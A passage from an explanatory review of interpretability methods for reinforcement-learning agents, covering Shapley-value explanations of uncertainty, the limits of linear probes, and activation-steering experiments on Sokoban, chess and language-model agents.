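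| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | Observational uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | Observational uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | Inherent uncertainty | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Minesweeper | Expected return | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
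| Minesweeper | Inherent uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

EXPOSURE also had the highest correlation for observational uncertainty in Minesweeper. Only EXPOSURE could explain the belief's entropy, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.56 against the two tic-tac-toe opponents and 0.59 in Minesweeper. It played tic-tac-toe about as well as the other agents and won 75.5% of Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5% for a baseline and 87.9% for optimal play. EXPOSURE has about four times as many parameters as the mask-aware DQN, but enlarging the DQN to a similar size didn't make it match EXPOSURE.

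Some Shapley values were negative. On one tic-tac-toe board, revealing the agent's own mark on the bottom edge raised observational uncertainty because it made a draw more likely. Revealing the opponent's weak move at the top lowered inherent uncertainty the most. An engineer could use maps of these values to check whether an agent's certainty depends on sensible features of the board.

For an action filter, the most important limit of EXPOSURE is that it does not cover epistemic uncertainty. Observational uncertainty is different, because even a perfectly trained agent would have it whenever cells were hidden. A driving agent built this way might have a full view of an oncoming car it had never trained on. Its observational uncertainty would be zero, and its estimate of inherent uncertainty would be extrapolated and could easily be too low.

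The correlations also measure only the order of the Shapley values, not their size. The "exact" values come from each agent's predictions on full boards, so a high correlation shows that the explanation matches those predictions, not that they are right. Larger inputs would need approximations because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, which exceeds a million at twenty features.

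EXPOSURE also doesn't show that the agent uses its uncertainty. The variance comes from the same belief as the mean, but the agent chooses by the mean alone. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) raise a more general version of this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, where they found that Shapley values for a value function explain its predictions and have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. Their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), proposes a different calculation for performance. The agent acts on partial information whenever it visits the state being explained and follows its usual policy elsewhere, and the explanation divides up the resulting change in return.

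### Why a successful probe is not enough

Farhadyar and colleagues also examined the tic-tac-toe agent with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers. They used it to predict whether a board would end in a win, loss or draw against a perfect opponent. Its balanced accuracy was 69% using the agent's belief and 43% using the raw board. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the three results, so guessing would score 33%. A similar probe explained 57% of the variation in expected return using the belief and 20% using the raw board.

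The raw board already determines the result under perfect play, so the network didn't add information. Training rearranged the board's information into a form that a simple classifier can read more easily. But the probe read the game's result and its expected return, not the agent's uncertainty.

A probe can also detect information that the agent never uses. Suppose the last layer of a network contains two numbers, x and y, and the Q-value of an action is 3x + 0y. If y is high in uncertain states, a probe can read uncertainty from it, but changing y has no effect on the Q-value or the action. EXPOSURE's belief probably contains such information, because it is trained to support variance predictions that don't affect the choice of action.

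The way to test for use is to change the internal numbers and see whether behaviour changes:

1. Find a direction w in the network's activations that corresponds to the concept, often by training a probe.
2. Add it to the activations g during a decision, so that g becomes g + αw, where α sets the strength.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and check whether the action changes in the predicted way.
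4. Repeat with random directions of similar length, since any large enough disturbance may change the action.

### Changing the plans of game-playing agents

Researchers have run such tests on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no explicit model of the game. Their probes could read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the level.

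The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction of movement to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent pushed the box along the long route and solved the level 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions. When they changed the agent's own route instead of the box's, the rates were 98.8% and 27.8%. The effect on the box's route was much weaker in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

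In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that an agent of the same type stores its plan in 59 channels, which are grids of internal numbers that hold the future paths of the boxes and the agent. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

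In the same study, editing the channels redirected the agent's own movement 53.2% of the time, while adding a probe's direction did so only 20.7% of the time. A probe can therefore find information that the agent uses even if adding the probe's direction often fails to change the agent's behavior, so a failed intervention is weak evidence that the information is unused. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tries to get around this problem in language-model agents by adding the changes in activations that naturally accompany a difference in value, instead of the probe's direction.

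Information inside a network can affect its output without determining it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) showed that Leela Chess Zero represents later moves in a winning sequence, and that disrupting these representations makes it less likely to find the right first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers preferred the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

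The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An explanation based on this estimate would therefore have given the wrong reason for the move. The researchers measured chess concepts such as king safety but not the network's uncertainty, so their results don't show whether a preference for safe play is a response to uncertainty.

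### Tests of uncertainty itself

None of these experiments changed a representation of uncertainty. No one seems to have published such a test on an agent that plays games or controls a robot, although several studies have read related signals.

In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to watch noisy moving dots and reach for a target on the left or right. Just before the agent touched a target, the critic's output was higher for easier displays and followed nearly the same pattern as people's confidence ratings. But a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so an accurate critic should estimate the probability of being correct whether or not the actor uses that estimate.

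*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* shows that a recurrent network trained only to estimate value can develop something like a belief about hidden states. Such a belief could include uncertainty, but that uncertainty may be hard to read accurately. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) extracted uncertainty estimates from the internal representations of ordinary recurrent agents without retraining them, but the estimates were overconfident.

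The closest tests of whether a model uses its uncertainty signals come from language models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They took 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in its activations between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activations on other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often. *U-Space* (2026) also found that changing activations along certain directions can induce uncertainty in a language model.

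Kumaran and colleagues' result is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. They sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction could partly encode a tendency to abstain, which is also the behaviour they measured. Other parts of their study make a role for confidence more plausible. For example, the model's confidence, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted which questions it later declined.

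A similar test on a driving agent could use a junction where the agent may creep forward for a better view before crossing. Researchers would compare pairs of situations with the same expected return and preferred action to find a direction in the agent's activations that separates familiar from unfamiliar traffic. If the agent crept forward more often when they added this direction, but not when they added random ones, and its estimates of the other cars' speeds stayed the same, this would be evidence that it uses its own uncertainty to choose actions. An ensemble's variance could help researchers find suitable pairs, but they would have to add the direction to the policy's own activations.
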